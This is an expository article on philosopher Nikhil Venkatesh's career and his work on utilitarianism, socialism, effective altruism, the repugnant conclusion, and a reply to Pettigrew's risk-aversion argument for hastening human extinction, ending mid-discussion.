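# Nikhil Venkatesh: career and work on utilitarianism, effective altruism and human extinction

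## Training, posts and publications

Nikhil Venkatesh is a moral and political philosopher who trained in Britain and now holds a Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship at the University of Sheffield. Most of his work defends utilitarianism, drawing on socialist thinkers, who have often been hostile to the theory. He has also written on population ethics (the branch of moral philosophy about how many people, and which people, should exist), on capitalism's record on the far future and, with Kacper Kowalczyk, on whether anyone should try to hasten human extinction. His University of Sheffield staff profile also lists trade unionism, Marxism, the ethics of data and AI, the philosophy of race and gender, and metaethics among his interests.

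Utilitarianism is the view that people morally ought to choose whichever option produces the greatest total well-being, where well-being is whatever makes a life worth living and every person's life has equal weight. According to LSE's *New paper Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* (2024), a notice of one of Venkatesh's articles, the theory promises to reduce morality to one principle that economists and policy analysts can readily use. Few moral philosophers accept it today, due in large part, according to the notice, to the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who attacked it in 1973.

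Effective altruism is the project, and the movement around it, of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, for instance through donations or the choice of a career. Longtermism, which developed within that movement, is the view that the best way to benefit others is to affect the very long-term future, which may mean thousands or even millions of years from now. Global priorities research is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. These three and utilitarianism are connected more by the people involved than by logic. For example, a utilitarian can doubt that anyone today can steer the distant future, and an effective altruist can reject utilitarianism.

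### Education and posts

Venkatesh studied philosophy, politics and economics at Corpus Christi College, Oxford, according to King's College London's *Nikhil Venkatesh*. One of his teachers there, Josh Parsons, encouraged him to read Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which set much of the agenda for population ethics. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh calls that moment crucial to his becoming a philosopher. Venkatesh (2020) acknowledges that his first journal article, *Repugnance and perfection*, grew out of his undergraduate thesis, which Teruji Thomas supervised.

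He then moved to University College London (UCL) for the MPhilStud, a research master's degree in philosophy. He describes his MPhilStud thesis, examined by Ulrike Heuer and Alex Voorhoeve, as an ancestor of his doctoral thesis. He was one of the London Arts and Humanities Partnership's 2018–19 students, and the partnership funded his doctorate. His outline for the partnership, *Utilitarianism, Socialism and Equality*, took up the objections that utilitarianism cuts people off from their own projects and attachments and that it neglects equality. The finished thesis discusses both, along with a third objection about harms that many people cause together.

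Venkatesh's primary supervisor was Véronique Munoz-Dardé, whom he names as the most important influence on his thesis. He also had supervisions with Heuer, Douglas Lavin, Joe Horton and Han van Wietmarschen, and spent a semester at the University of Michigan working with Peter Railton. Railton is well known for defending consequentialism against the charge that it alienates people from what they care about. Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Jonathan Wolff and Michael Otsuka examined the doctorate. During these years Venkatesh also worked as an administrative assistant at the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London, and as a teaching assistant at UCL, the job listed on his author page at the left-wing magazine New Socialist.

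His next post was in the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics (LSE), which listed him as an LSE Philosophy Fellow in February 2024. He had probably arrived well before that, since *Repugnance and perfection* was added to the LSE's repository in September 2022, before he had completed his doctorate. In 2024–25 he was the Yeoh Tiong Lay Early Career Research Fellow at the Dickson Poon School of Law, King's College London, which still lists him as an affiliate member.

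Venkatesh then took up a fellowship at the University of Sheffield, whose *Live research projects* lists its title as "Towards a Left-Utilitarianism" and its funder as the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that pays for academic research. Left-utilitarianism is Venkatesh's own term for his attempt to combine utilitarian ethics with socialist thought. The university does not publish the fellowship's start or end date. He was there by 28 November 2025, when the university's repository added his article *Capitalism and the very long term* (2025) with Sheffield as his affiliation, so the fellowship most likely began in 2025, after his year at King's.

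### Ties to global priorities research

Some of the money for his doctorate came from organisations close to effective altruism. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research awarded him a fellowship. The foundation, directed by MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, ran from 2018 to 2024 and promoted academic work in the field. Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, gave £278,488 for this purpose, according to its grant entry *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*. The year of Venkatesh's award is uncertain. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists the 2022 cohort, which includes two of his fellow philosophy students at UCL but not him.

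He also had a grant facilitated by Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants. In the thesis he describes Tyler John, a grantmaker there, as a valuable philosophical interlocutor. In a later paper, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh thank Longview for financial help.

Kacper Kowalczyk is a philosopher who works on ethics and decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. He was at UCL, with Longview funding of his own, when he and Venkatesh wrote their paper for the journal *The Monist*. Venkatesh had already thanked him for comments on the thesis. Both belonged to the UCL Global Priorities Reading Group, whose other members gave them feedback on the paper. Richard Pettigrew, the philosopher whose argument about extinction they set out to rebut, also gave them feedback.

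Venkatesh also took part in the field's main series of meetings. In the acknowledgements to the capitalism article, he thanks the audience at the 13th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research, held on 4–5 December 2023, for comments on a version of the paper, which means that he presented it there. According to the programme, Global Priorities Institute's *13th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, the workshop had two themes: longtermism, including arguments against it, and general problems in choosing between causes. His anticapitalist paper, addressed to longtermists, fitted the first. He also presented it to quite different audiences, including the LSE's moral and political philosophy seminar and the effective altruism society at Lancaster University.

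The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at the University of Oxford for philosophy, economics and psychology, hosted that workshop. Neither Sheffield nor King's mentions a post at GPI in its account of Venkatesh's career, and he names none in the thesis. In its bibliography, GPI marks its staff with a star and its research affiliates with another sign, and his name has neither. In the capitalism article, he thanks two GPI staff members, Andreas Mogensen and Jacob Barrett, among others.

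Teruji Thomas also has a star, and he gave a talk on population ethics under uncertainty, *The multiverse and the veil* (Thomas 2022), at GPI's tenth workshop. But he supervised Venkatesh's undergraduate thesis before GPI existed. GPI dates its founding to 2018 (MacAskill, a co-founder, says 2017), and Venkatesh had already finished a master's thesis by the autumn of 2018. Thomas's supervision explains how Venkatesh came to population ethics early and with careful guidance, but it does not amount to an institutional link with GPI.

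The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It had produced many journal articles and working papers, and it left its research agendas online for others to take up. Its workshop series has continued. GPI's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research* lists workshops up to the fifteenth, in December 2024, and PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* advertised a sixteenth at Oxford for 23–24 June 2026, with the ethics of transformative AI among its subjects.

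Venkatesh has held grants for global priorities research and taken part in it, but his jobs have been elsewhere. After receiving this funding, he departed from orthodox views by urging longtermists to take anticapitalism seriously. In January 2025 he posted that argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he had earlier published a piece called "Why not socialism?".

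### The 2021 statement on the repugnant conclusion

In 2021 Venkatesh put his name to a document about the repugnant conclusion, a claim that Parfit formulated in *Reasons and Persons*. The claim is that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members would have lives barely worth living.

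Suppose one population has ten billion people, each with a well-being of 100, and another has two trillion people, each with a well-being of 1. The totals are one trillion and two trillion, so anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must prefer the second. Parfit found this unacceptable. He hoped for a "Theory X" that would avoid it and still give sensible answers elsewhere, and much of the field has been looking for one ever since. Many philosophers have also taken the conclusion as a quick refutation of total utilitarianism.

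In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and 26 co-authors (2021), mostly philosophers and economists, argue that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should no longer be the central goal driving research in population ethics. They credit the conclusion with inspiring the field's pioneering stage, but think it now receives too much attention. Their first point of agreement is that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate.

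The signatories agreed that a theory should not be rejected solely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Someone could sign and still count that implication as a serious mark against a theory, as long as other considerations could outweigh it. The signatories did not declare the conclusion true, or endorse utilitarianism or any other theory that implies it.

It is a separate question how much weight the agreement of 29 people should carry. Philosophers mostly write alone, and a joint declaration can look like an attempt to settle an open question by headcount. But population ethics has always included economists, who are used to co-authorship and to advising governments, and a policy adviser may well want to know what specialists agree on. The 29 are not a random sample of the field. They include several leading figures in effective altruism, among them MacAskill, Toby Ord and Hilary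 Greaves. They also include Torbjörn Tännsjö, who had long argued that people should simply accept the conclusion. Venkatesh, then a doctoral student, had published his own treatment of the problem the year before.

### Publications

The list below combines the records of Sheffield, LSE and PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. Each year given is that of the journal volume, and a few pieces appeared online earlier. As of June 2026, Sheffield listed no articles from that year.

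- 2020: *Repugnance and Perfection*, Philosophy & Public Affairs, on the repugnant conclusion.
- 2021: *Surveillance Capitalism: a Marx-inspired account*, Philosophy, which applies Marx's analysis of industrial capitalists and workers to firms, such as Google and Facebook, that harvest and sell data about their users.
- 2021: *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, Analysis, on whether a person's rejecting consequentialism could itself produce the best outcome.
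- 2021: *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Utilitas, with 28 co-authors.
- 2022: *Against Commitment*, Philosophical Studies, a reply to Williams.
- 2023: *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, doctoral thesis, UCL.
- 2023: *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society, on outcomes that many people bring about together although no single act seems to make a difference.
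- 2024: *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, Topoi.
- 2024: *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, The Monist, with Kowalczyk.
- 2025: *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, Moral Philosophy and Politics.
- 2025: *Utilitarianism is a form of egalitarianism*, Ergo.
- 2025: review of Jesse Spafford's *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, Mind.

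## Defending utilitarianism with socialist ideas

In his doctoral thesis, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against three objections, all of which he finds in Bernard Williams's essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). The Integrity Objection is that utilitarians must treat even their deepest projects as dispensable. The problem of pre-emption concerns harms that would happen whatever any one person did. The objection from equality is that utilitarians do not care who gets what. Venkatesh's replies all draw on the socialist idea that people depend on one another for nearly everything they do. He thinks utilitarianism is easier to defend once philosophers recognise this.

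Utilitarians and socialists were often allies in the early nineteenth century. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, supported democratic reform, and his follower Francis Place helped to legalise trade unions. Early socialists such as Robert Owen used Bentham's greatest happiness principle to criticise industrial capitalism. As class conflict grew, utilitarianism became the theory of the bourgeoisie and socialists turned against it. Venkatesh thinks both sides lost by this, because utilitarians settled for modest reforms and socialists who won power had no developed moral theory to guide them through hard trade-offs. His history is brief and parts of it are open to dispute, but his replies to Williams do not depend on it.

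### The Integrity Objection

Williams's best-known example is George, an unemployed chemist who recently graduated. A laboratory offers him a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and turns the job down, even though his unemployment is hurting his family and another chemist would take the job and push the research in a more dangerous direction. A utilitarian would conclude that George should accept. In a companion case, an army captain is about to execute twenty innocent prisoners, but will free nineteen if Jim, a foreigner, shoots one.

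The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare took these as counterexamples, but Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, and he later denied that he had been trying to refute the theory by counterexample. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford read him as complaining that utilitarianism demands too much. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, argues that the objection is about psychology: people who accept utilitarianism cannot be committed to their projects, because they must regard those projects impartially and as dispensable. The right interpretation is still debated, and Marshall (2025) proposes another in *The Meaning of Integrity*, a master's thesis at McMaster University.

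For Williams, a project can be anything from a wish to feed one's family to a political cause. A commitment is a project that partly makes someone who they are. Being an opera-lover after years of listening and arguing can be a commitment, but enjoying a tune from an aria is not. Someone regards a project as dispensable if they treat giving it up as a live option. George could imagine taking the weapons job, and he might take it if someone held a gun to his wife's head. But he does not ordinarily weigh it as an option, and if he is forced to consider it, he has to think in an unfamiliar and disturbing way. A utilitarian would decide whether to take the job the same way they decide anything else, by asking which option produces more well-being.

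Venkatesh sets out the objection in four steps:

1. A person who is committed to a project cannot regard it as dispensable.
2. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards every project as dispensable.
3. So nobody can both accept utilitarianism and have commitments.
4. An adequate moral theory should permit commitments, so utilitarianism is inadequate.

He grants everything up to step 3. Many utilitarians do too, but reply that their theory is self-effacing, meaning that people would produce better outcomes if they didn't believe it and so, by its own standard, shouldn't. Derek Parfit and Peter Railton argued along these lines. If everyone always aimed at the best outcome, there would be no close friendships or reliable promises, and the world would be worse.

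In *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, Venkatesh replies that nothing follows from this about what any one person should believe. He borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman. A child falls through the ice on a pond while several adults stand around the edge. If two or more of them go out, they will all fall in. Yet an adult who knows that nobody else will move ought to go. Similarly, if nearly everyone else keeps loving their friends and keeping their promises, one more consequentialist might do a lot of good without much harm to those practices. Venkatesh imagines a politician who is always ready to break promises to reach a position from which to relieve poverty. Many readers will find that politician alarming, which may win Williams some sympathy. The paper shows that Parfit and Railton's inference fails, but not that each person ought to accept consequentialism.

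In the thesis, Venkatesh also answers the related complaint that commitments seem to make some considerations irrelevant, rather than merely outweighing them. An honest judge does not count a bribe as even a weak reason to convict, whereas a utilitarian has to count anything that affects well-being. Venkatesh replies that if George's commitment makes it impossible for him to take the job for a higher salary, utilitarianism does not require him to take it, since it never requires the impossible. If he could take it, a utilitarian must also count the harm of dropping his commitment, which would distress him and might end decades of useful campaigning. This reply will often give the verdict that Williams's supporters want, but they would still object that it gives the salary some weight.

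### Why other moral principles rule out commitment

Venkatesh's main answer to Williams is to reject step 4. *Against commitment* (Venkatesh 2022) argues that a moral theory should not permit commitments in Williams's sense. He objects to refusing to consider giving up a marriage, career or political cause, not to having one.

Venkatesh's argument starts from the fact that people depend on one another. They need things that others have made. A birdwatcher, for example, needs binoculars, a coat and the free time that a productive economy allows. People also need shared social meanings. As the philosopher Joseph Raz observed, someone with an inborn gift for healing could not be a doctor in a society that had no such role. Much of what people do also matters to them because of its effects on others, as when a scientist hopes that later generations will use her results. Venkatesh combines this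 interdependence with three moral principles, each of which non-utilitarians can accept.

He calls one of them Rescue: people who can save others in their immediate vicinity from serious and urgent danger ought to consider doing so. The principle is weak because it requires only that they consider it, but anyone who accepts it must often consider setting projects aside if such chances come up often. Venkatesh argues that they do, because trade now makes distant people "immediate" in the morally relevant sense, including the woman who stitched your trainers and the child who picks through a refuse heap where your plastic bags end up. If charities can save lives as cheaply as effective altruists believe, then well-off people face emergencies all the time. Even someone who doubts this should take it seriously enough to investigate, and an honest investigator has to be ready to act on the answer.

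The argument depends heavily on a stretched sense of "immediate". Most people accept a duty of rescue because of cases like a child drowning in front of them, and they could still deny that a supply chain creates the same duty. Venkatesh's criterion also leaves out people in the far future, with whom nobody alive is mutually interdependent. He notes that many people think they have less of a duty to rescue future generations, a view that longtermists would resist.

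The argument from Non-Instrumentalisation, which Venkatesh draws from Parfit, does not depend on assumptions about charities. Parfit described a gangster who, during an earthquake, uses a stranger's body to save his own child, causing the stranger a minor injury. Parfit thought that the act was not wrong but the gangster's attitude was, because he would have done the same however much it harmed the stranger. Venkatesh infers that anyone who uses other people to pursue a project should sometimes be prepared to give up the project for their sake. Since every project uses other people, this applies to every project. This seems the strongest of his three arguments. A defender of Williams could still say that a committed person would give way in extreme cases, as Williams always allowed. Venkatesh answers that this readiness has to be part of a person's normal outlook, not something that appears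 only in a crisis.

The last principle, Responsibility, is that everyone whose actions contribute to the social processes that produce injustice has a responsibility to work to remedy it. It comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose example is the clothing industry, in which factory workers endure low pay and unsafe conditions that no single firm or shopper could end. Someone who loves fashion helps to sustain this system and so ought to join with others to change it. If they succeeded, following fashion might become very different or impossible, so a sincere campaigner has to consider that they might lose it. This argument is less convincing, because accepting that a better world might have no place for your hobby is not quite the same as being willing to give it up yourself.

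If any of the three arguments works, people who hold the principle in question cannot use the Integrity Objection against utilitarianism, because their own views also rule out commitment. They might reply that utilitarianism rules it out necessarily, while their principles do so only because of how the world happens to be. Venkatesh gives this reply little weight, since moral theories are for the actual world.

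But Williams might have taken this result as one more reason to distrust morality, since he went on to criticise Kantian ethics on similar grounds, and later morality in general. Venkatesh therefore turns to alienation. He accepts that people who regard their projects as dispensable distance themselves somewhat from what they care about. But people who refuse to question their projects cut themselves off from everyone else, as Railton had argued. Drawing on Marx and Bakunin, Venkatesh adds that this second kind of distance damages the projects too. Someone who ignores other people's part in her work misunderstands the work, and she will find less meaning in it if she does not value the people it depends on and serves.

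Venkatesh calls it a small step from recognising all this to asking whether a project ought to continue, but the step may be larger than he suggests. A devoted doctor can know exactly how much she owes to nurses, taxpayers and patients, value them all, and never consider leaving medicine. Venkatesh has good reasons to oppose commitments that people hold in ignorance of others, but weaker reasons to oppose those they hold with full knowledge of others.

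### Pre-emption and collectivist utilitarianism

George's case raises a separate difficulty because the research will go ahead even if he refuses the job. In pre-emption cases, one person's act makes no difference to the outcome because someone else would have brought about the same result.

Suppose two factories stand on a river, and waste from either would poison it. Factory A dumps its waste. Factory B holds back, but would have dumped if A had not. A's manager can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, and B's manager has dumped nothing. Neither has made the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been, so a utilitarian who looks at each manager separately finds no wrong act, even though together they could have kept the river clean. Young's example of the clothing industry has a similar structure, because a manufacturer who paid more would lose business to a harsher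 rival, and the workers would be no better off.

Venkatesh takes the problem seriously because it suggests that utilitarianism cannot deal with some of the modern world's most pressing problems. It also puts the utilitarian aim of making a difference in conflict with that of achieving the best outcome. Socialists make a similar complaint, that utilitarians look at individuals when they should look at classes, parties or states, and so neglect large structural changes.

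His answer is a view he calls collectivist utilitarianism. He develops it both for groups that can themselves act as agents and for cases without any such group. His paper on self-effacement, published two years before he completed the thesis, gives a simple example of how a consequentialist can assess a group. Fred and Mary have a garden that needs watering and weeding. It would be best if one watered and the other weeded. If both water, the plants will be waterlogged. But each is tired and expects the other to do nothing, which would make watering the more urgent task. So each ought to water without weeding, but there is also a sense in which Fred and Mary together ought not to do that.

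Venkatesh uses this distinction to argue that consequentialism may be self-effacing for groups even if it is not for individuals. A society that accepted it might lose friendship and promising, but one person's accepting it would not have that effect. Consequentialists could then oppose social pressure on people to give up their hobbies and relationships, while still holding that each person ought to do so. He admits that this is odd, because groups would have to discourage their members from accepting a morality that is true and that each member is right to accept.

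Assessing groups gives the verdict most people want about the river, that the two factories together ought to have kept it clean. It is harder to say what A's manager should do if she is certain that B will dump regardless. A judgement about the pair does not settle that by itself, and the pair may have no way of making decisions.

### Equality

Williams also wrote that utilitarianism is indifferent to justice and equity, and the liberal philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin thought it had a similar flaw. This is correct about well-being, since utilitarians do not mind how a fixed total is distributed. In *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, Venkatesh (2025) argues that egalitarians should not mind either. He imagines a rich and powerful man whose migraines make his life worse than that of the woman who cleans his office. She has a thousandth of his wealth and faces discrimination,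 but she is healthy and has a happy family. If equality meant equal well-being, there would be some reason to cut her wages and give him the money, which few egalitarians would accept. He argues that egalitarians all favour a more equal distribution of wealth, whether for its own sake or for its effects. He concedes that the example does not refute those who want to equalise well-being.

Utilitarians have a familiar reason to favour equal wealth. An extra pound does more good for someone who has few pounds than for someone who has many, which is known as diminishing marginal utility. If, for example, each doubling of a person's wealth adds 1 unit to their well-being, then moving £10,000 from someone with £1 million to someone with £10,000 doubles the poorer person's wealth and adds 1 unit to their well-being. The richer person keeps 99 per cent of their wealth and loses about 0.01 units.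 Total well-being rises by about 0.99 units, although total wealth stays the same.

Venkatesh's newer argument is about relative wealth. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot found that health worsens at each step down the social ladder, even among people who can easily afford food, housing and medicine, so a lack of basic goods cannot explain the pattern. Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, who study the social effects of inequality, found that problems such as violence and poor mental health are more common in more unequal societies. These effects give utilitarians a reason to redistribute only if relative poverty hurts the poor more than relative wealth helps the rich, and Venkatesh cites some evidence that it does. If so, utilitarians might favour a policy that made the rich much poorer and the poor slightly poorer, because the poor would gain more from the narrower gap than they lost in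 money. A rule of making the worst-off as wealthy as possible would forbid that policy, so utilitarianism can be more egalitarian than that rule in this respect.

In this argument, hierarchy links wealth to well-being. Poorer people are more exposed to exploitation and domination, have less control over their lives, and suffer more stress and anxiety about status. Those at the top may gain something, but there are fewer exploiters than people they exploit.

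Studies that compare countries have found mixed results, with inequality linked to higher reported well-being, lower well-being, or neither. Venkatesh responds that people in different cultures answer such surveys differently, and that inequality in poor countries may accompany rapid growth. He puts more trust in studies within single countries, some of which find that inequality goes with lower well-being, as he expects. These are reasonable points, but the argument about relative wealth is still less well supported than the one from diminishing marginal utility.

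Critics also object that such egalitarianism is merely contingent, because utilitarians favour equality only given certain facts about human beings and would stop if those facts were different. Venkatesh replies by comparing utilitarianism with Martin O'Neill's "non-intrinsic egalitarianism", a theory that most philosophers would call egalitarian. O'Neill thinks that unequal wealth is bad because it leads to status hierarchies, domination, servility, loss of self-respect and damaged social relations. His view also depends on facts. O'Neill calls the connection between unequal wealth and these harms a "deep social fact", and Venkatesh points out that utilitarians can rely on it too, since the harms also reduce well-being.

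Utilitarianism is sometimes more egalitarian than O'Neill's theory. Suppose that two groups, one much richer than the other, do not know of each other's existence. No one in either group dominates or defers to anyone in the other, so O'Neill's reasons for opposing inequality do not apply, but a utilitarian would still want to move wealth to the poorer group. In other cases utilitarians accept more inequality, for example if a poor country can industrialise only by becoming less equal. O'Neill might accept that inequality too, because he also values things other than equality.

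The remaining difference is that O'Neill thinks domination and servility are bad in themselves, and a utilitarian does not. Venkatesh considers this unimportant, because a utilitarian can still regret a hierarchy that produces the best available outcome, just as one can regret a death that was needed to save five others. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks a contented servant is wronged even if nobody's life would go better without the arrangement. Utilitarians could say that being dominated makes a life worse even for someone who does not mind it, and Venkatesh leaves that option open. The egalitarian conclusion would then come from a theory of what makes lives go well, which utilitarianism does not itself supply.

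### The repugnant conclusion

The repugnant conclusion raises a similar worry about adding up well-being, but across populations of different sizes. In *Repugnance and Perfection*, Venkatesh restates Parfit's claim in terms of welfare. His version, RC1, is that some large enough population of lives with very low positive welfare would be better than ten billion excellent lives. He argues that the repugnant conclusion is easier to accept than it first appears, a view that fits the 2021 statement he later signed.

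Parfit's "Up Down Argument" shows why RC1 is hard to avoid. For example, suppose ten billion people have a welfare level of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding two trillion people at level 1 seems to be an improvement, because everyone in the original population is better off and the new lives are worth living. Moving everyone to level 2 then seems to be a further improvement, because it increases equality, total welfare and average welfare, which was about 1.5. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C, then about two trillion lives at level 2 are better than the ten billion at level 100.

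People who recoil from this usually imagine drab lives of nothing but what Parfit called "muzak and potatoes". Venkatesh describes other lives whose welfare is barely positive overall. Some are excellent but very short. "Roller-coaster" lives mix great joys with great suffering. A "Job" life is wonderful until a long period of misery at the end, and a "Cinderella" life has its misery first. "Chronically irritated" lives have the same friendships, art and achievements as excellent lives, but a constant background pain takes away most of the benefit. RC1 requires only that enough lives of at least one such kind could be better than the ten billion excellent ones.

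This matters for perfectionism, the view that the best things in life, such as love, art and great achievement, have special value. James Griffin and Parfit hoped it would help block the repugnant conclusion, because those things would disappear from lives barely worth living. Venkatesh replies that they disappear from drab lives but not from Cinderella lives or chronically irritated ones. A much larger population of people living either of these last two kinds of life would contain more of the best things, and perhaps better ones, since more artists could learn from one another. So perfectionists have a reason to accept RC1. Someone could still reject it by giving great weight to the extra suffering or to average welfare, and Venkatesh allows that such views are not implausible.

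He distinguishes RC1 from a stronger claim, RC2, on which a large enough population of any kind of barely positive lives would be better, even if the lives were drab. Perfectionists have good reason to reject RC2. But the Up Down Argument supports RC2 just as well as RC1, so anyone who keeps all its premises has to accept both. Accepting only RC1 requires holding that two lives with equal welfare can add different amounts of value to the world. Utilitarians who rank populations by total well-being cannot hold this, so they are committed to RC2. The variety of lives that makes RC1 more palatable does not make a world of muzak and potatoes easier for them to accept.

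## Should aversion to risk lead us to hasten human extinction?

Anyone who adds up well-being across populations has to ask whether humanity's survival would be good, since future people might be very happy or very miserable. Many longtermists think that preventing extinction is among the best things anyone can do. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that if longtermists' assumptions are combined with an aversion to risk, they support hastening extinction instead. In "Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction", Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that other people's attitudes to risk should not usually bind us, that Pettigrew's method fails when applied to future people, and that even a very risk-averse person should not work to end humanity.

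### Risk-weighted expected utility

According to standard decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by its probability and add up the results. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who values each new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has an expected utility of 50, so under the standard theory she should go there. But many people would choose the 49, and that choice does not seem irrational.

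The philosopher Lara Buchak therefore defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory on which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. The value of an option is the sum, over every possible outcome x, of:

[r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] × u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of x, p(≥x) is the probability of getting something at least as good as x, and p(>x) is the probability of getting something better. The risk function r represents the person's attitude to risk, and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, each outcome's weight is its probability, as in the standard theory. If r(x) = x², worse outcomes get extra weight. Seeing 100 species then has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, and seeing none has a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The gamble is therefore worth 25, so Sheila takes the 49.

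Buchak thinks that many risk functions are rational, but that people choosing for someone else should use that person's attitude to risk, if they know it, rather than their own. If they don't know it, they should use the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak suggests caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. The risk function r(x) = x² gives a ratio of three to one.

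### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew first made his argument in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) and revised it later that year as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* The Monist published the final version in 2024, in the same issue as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply.

He imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and improve future lives, while the Quiet End Foundation works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any one time.

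| Future | Utility | Probability without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has the higher expected utility, because the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one. But if the donor's risk function is r(x) = x², the happy future has a weight of 1 in 10 billion and the miserable one a weight of about 2 in 10 million, which is 2,000 times as great. The donor should then choose the Quiet End Foundation.

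Pettigrew gets the same result with much milder risk aversion, as long as the risk function is steeper than about x^1.5. A person with that function would value Sheila's gamble at about 35 species, which does not seem unreasonable.

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a case about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. If the leader continues, they may reach the summit or all fall and be badly injured. She cannot consult the others, but she knows three of the eight are risk-averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though the majority would go on. He infers that when a choice might harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more risk-averse. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a donor who is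 not risk-averse may have to favour extinction.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion must be wrong but cannot find the mistake, and he offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

### Whose attitudes to risk should count?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. For Buchak, such an attitude is a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. If it tells us nothing about what is good for them, we have little reason to follow it, unless we are their legal proxies or elected representatives. If it does tell us what is good for them, a different problem arises. Suppose that a government has to choose between two policies that affect only Ann and Bob:

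| Chance | Ann, first policy | Bob, first policy | Ann, second policy | Bob, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| 1% | Small benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit |
| 98% | Small benefit | Nothing | Small benefit | Nothing |

For example, let the small benefit be worth 1 and the large one 5, and let both people have the risk function x². The first policy is worth 1 to Ann and the second about 0.98, because she dislikes the small chance of getting nothing. The first is worth 0.0005 to Bob and the second 0.0004. Bob will probably get nothing either way, so he prefers a chance at the larger prize. Both of them prefer the first policy. Yet in every row the two policies provide the same pair of benefits and differ at most in who gets which. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that four claims cannot all be true:

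1. People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
2. Those preferences are risk-averse in a way that Buchak's theory allows.
3. A policy is better than another if it is in the best interest of everyone affected.
4. An impartial policy-maker should find two policies equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits.

The first three claims together favour the first policy, while the fourth makes the two policies equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give up the first claim. On their view, people may still rationally prefer safer or riskier options, but their preferences don't determine what is best for them, which removes one reason for deferring to those preferences.

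Someone could instead give up the fourth claim and accept only "prospect impartiality", which requires indifference between policies only when they offer people the same set of individual prospects. Ann and Bob's policies offer different sets. The first gives one person a certain small benefit and the other a 1% chance of a large one, and the second offers neither prospect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that both kinds of impartiality are plausible and that the two are consistent. That is true, but it does not force anyone to accept both. Their point about third parties is better. If choosing the first policy made a stranger worse off, that would be hard to justify when the pattern of benefits was certain to be the same either way. A utilitarian would find it especially hard, since total well-being is also the same in every row. Prospect impartiality therefore offers little help to the total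 utilitarians whom Pettigrew is addressing.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also ask why risk-averse attitudes should get extra weight. People can complain that we took too many risks for them or too few. Treating these complaints equally might mean using the average of all reasonable attitudes to risk. Buchak concedes that the only reason to favour risk-averse attitudes seems to be that this fits our intuitions about cases, so the argument for favouring them depends heavily on the hikers example.

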